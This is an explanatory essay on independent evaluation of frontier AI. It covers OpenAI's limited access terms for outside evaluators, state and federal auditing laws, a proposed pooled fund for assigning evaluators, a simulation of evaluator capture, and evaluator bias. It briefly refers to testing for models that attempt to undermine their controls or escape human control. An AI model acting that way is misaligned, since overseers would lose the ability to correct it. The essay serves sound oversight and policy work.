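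Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two could talk to employees. These terms clearly fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. OpenAI may still be meeting its commitments under the White House accord, as the company says, because it promised less access there.

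Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, but its main criticisms are based on terms that OpenAI and the evaluators published. OpenAI told its critics that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

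Thezvi was glad the agreements existed and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. But he noted that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, so a model could do well in all four assessments even if OpenAI had broken a promise about how it would test or release the model. He also doubted Goodfire's independence, because its work looked to him like ordinary contract work for OpenAI. However, Goodfire had reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

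By December, critics had turned to what the assessments could show. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to Apollo. It also reported that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definite finding. These may be the same limits that Apollo had described in November. Either way, if Apollo reports that it found no attempts by models to undermine their controls, readers should check how much it could examine before they treat that as a pass.

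### What American laws require

If outside evaluation remains voluntary, a company can stop inviting an evaluator whose reports it dislikes. Several American states have passed laws on outside evaluation, but most of these laws don't require any company to be evaluated. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements.

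| Law | Passed | What it sets up | What it makes compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | May 2026 | A pilot in which the state approves up to five IVOs | No evaluation |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Outside audits of how large AI developers handle catastrophic risks | An audit every year, starting in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | State approval for IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods | Approval of would-be IVOs by 2028, but no evaluation |
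| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | A state register of AI auditors | Registration of auditors by 2029, but no evaluation |

Only the Illinois law requires an AI developer to let someone else check its work. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the companies. A lot will depend on what that phrase means in practice, because an auditor who owns no shares in a company but relies on its yearly fee has the same incentive to pass it as the auditors in Gujarat who were paid by the plants they audited.

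Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for testing, because those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This could encourage more testing, but if companies can choose among the approved IVOs, it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the California laws. Neither law requires them to submit to an evaluation, so endorsing them was easy, though it may still show that the companies welcome scrutiny. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a federal bill that would go further. The FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. OpenAI has said it supports the part about IVOs.

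### Paying for a test without choosing the tester

A compulsory audit can still be poor if the company picks the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one could go to another. Many risky securities ended up with top ratings.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring AI companies to pay in advance into a fund for evaluations, with no say in who does them. Each company's fee would depend on the expected work, based on factors such as how many families of models it had, how often it changed them and how hard they were to assess. If the fund needed $30 million a year and three companies accounted for 60, 30 and 10 percent of the work, they might pay $18 million, $9 million and $3 million.

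Compulsory fees have precedents. American public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees that help fund the regulator's review of their trials. Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on Meta for more once the money runs out.

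An administrator, governed separately from the companies and the evaluators, would divide the money among five accounts. The first would pay for ordinary evaluations. The second, a protected reserve, would pay for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The third would pay for better methods and new evaluators, the fourth for public reports, and the fifth for running the fund.

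Suppose a company has a new model that needs testing. Three evaluators each submit a plan covering what they would test, how, and what access they would need. They ask for $1.5 million, $2 million and $2.4 million. A committee rejects the cheapest plan because its team has too little expertise, then compares the other two on cost. The company can object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it can't ask for a different evaluator in the hope of a more favorable report.

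The winner is paid in stages, as it finishes collecting data, hands over its evidence and delivers its report. It gets no extra money for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Kalkar and colleagues would also stop evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain services to their clients. Otherwise, an evaluator could follow the rules on a small testing fee and still be lenient because of a large consulting contract.

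If a company refused to hand over records, an independent arbitrator would decide whether it had to. An evaluator who still couldn't see enough would report "insufficient evidence" instead of a pass or a fail. This is one of the best ideas in the proposal because it removes much of the reward for hiding records. A company that needs a pass to sell its model gains nothing by withholding records the evaluator needs to give one.

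The proposal has the same central idea as the Gujarat experiment but replaces random assignment at a fixed fee with bidding. Bidding lets evaluators undercut each other, and the committee might not notice that a cheap plan was not thorough enough. Kalkar and colleagues would allow rotation instead, and they would have an oversight body check a sample of finished evaluations and consider the results in later assignments. Random assignment among qualified evaluators at a fixed price would probably be harder to manipulate, but it would work badly if only one or two groups had the skills for a particular test.

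Most of the institutions in the plan don't exist yet, so there is no evidence on how well it would work for AI. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, because they work for organisations such as the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, and evaluators would receive much of the money. Evidence from other fields supports their argument, but this interest is a reason to look closely at who would govern the fund.

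### An evaluator that lives on fees

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated the opposite arrangement, in which AI companies provide much of an evaluator's income. Their market has six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, investors, news media and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 rounds, the companies divide their budgets among research, safety and product development. The evaluator then scores their models, and customers and investors respond.

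In ordinary runs, the evaluator doesn't charge the companies. To simulate "capture", in which an evaluator comes to depend on the companies it tests, the researchers had it charge a fee for each attempt at its tests and publish the best score. Paying companies also got an early hint about how the evaluator would score new tests, and some companies had extra money from a parent company to spend on attempts. None of these changes let the evaluator falsify a score.

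Dave and colleagues ran one version of the simulation in which the companies' decisions followed fixed rules and another in which language models made them. They had expected capture to move customers towards companies that invested in safety, but the two runs with language models didn't show this. One company, Apex, gained about 8 percentage points of market share while the share of its budget that it spent on safety fell by about 2 points. Average spending on safety across the market also fell slightly. They explain that extra attempts and early hints help whichever company is best placed to use them, however much it cares about safety.

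The two versions also gave different results on competition. With fixed rules, capture made the market more concentrated on average over 30 runs, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if capture had no effect. With language models, the market became less concentrated. As expected, though, capture slightly widened the gap between a model's published scores and how well it served its customers in both runs with language models.

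Dave and colleagues acknowledge that two runs are far too few to establish any of this. They also chose settings that would make the effects of capture easy to see, such as publishing scores without a delay. They present the simulation as a way to find ideas worth testing, not as a forecast. It is most useful as a reminder that an evaluator can favour its customers without lying, by selling them more attempts or an early look at the test. Contracts with real evaluators should therefore limit both.

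### Outsiders who know less and need permission

A company's own engineers know how they trained a model and where it tends to fail, while METR's team had six days to understand the Hugging Face attack. The company might therefore object that outsiders are worse at testing its models. This is a good argument for giving outsiders more time and information, but it doesn't show that insiders should do all the testing.

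Finding a fault helps only if someone then acts on it or reports it. Suppose a company's own testers find the fault in 80 percent of unsafe models, but the company acts on it or publishes it only half the time. An outside evaluator finds the fault in 50 percent, but always reports it. The company then acts on or publishes faults in 40 percent of unsafe models, and the outsider reports faults in 50 percent. If the two work independently, together they cover 70 percent. The real numbers are unknown, and a company with very honest managers might do better than an outsider with poor access, but using both is almost always better than relying on one.

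Companies also have secrets to protect. An evaluator with full access could leak the model itself, or details that would help a competitor or a criminal. Kalkar and colleagues suggest security checks on evaluators, legal penalties for leaks, and controlled systems that prevent file copying. The regulator could see the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, found and couldn't examine. Nobody knows yet how much protection is enough to keep companies from refusing access without letting them use secrecy to hide a failure.

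Testers' dependence on companies' goodwill is harder to deal with. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that an auditor who writes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Donations can help. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. That should make it much easier for METR to turn down a company's money, but a company can still refuse to give it access.

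Until a law guarantees evaluators access, companies could make it harder for themselves to end an agreement with an evaluator. Members of Meta's Oversight Board have contracts with a trust, and a separate group of trustees has to agree before anyone ends a member's contract early. An AI company could sign a two-year agreement with an evaluator and let an outside arbitrator decide whether there was a good reason to end it sooner. A company that wanted honest reports would lose very little by doing this.

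### Evaluators who worry about AI

Some critics have the opposite concern, that evaluators are too eager to find danger. Summerfield and colleagues made a similar complaint about research on scheming. Many people take up AI safety testing because they think AI could be catastrophic. Kalkar and colleagues cite a report in which the Center for Democracy & Technology found that evaluators and AI companies' employees often share social circles and have similar ideas about what the risks are, and warned of an ideological "monoculture".

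Close ties could make an evaluator go easy on former colleagues. Shared ideas can also affect what evaluators test. If everyone in the field worries about AI systems escaping human control, they may spend little time testing for more common harms, such as a hiring program that treats some applicants unfairly. Kalkar and colleagues think the new laws already focus too much on catastrophic risks.

Excluding everyone with strong views would be a mistake, since it would rule out many of the people who know most about the subject. Evaluators can have opinions about AI and still reach fair verdicts if their methods keep those opinions from deciding the result. They can set their criteria in advance and link each finding to evidence that someone else can check. The funder can also avoid paying more for alarming results, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

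There is little evidence on how biased AI evaluators are, but it wouldn't be hard to collect some. Kalkar and colleagues suggest planting test cases in evaluators' ordinary work. To detect a bias towards alarm, these should include harmless records that look suspicious as well as real failures that look harmless. A funder could also give the same 100 doubtful records to two teams, one of people who worry a great deal about AI and one of people who don't. If the first team called 30 of the records dangerous and the second called 10, at least 20 of the verdicts would depend on who was judging.
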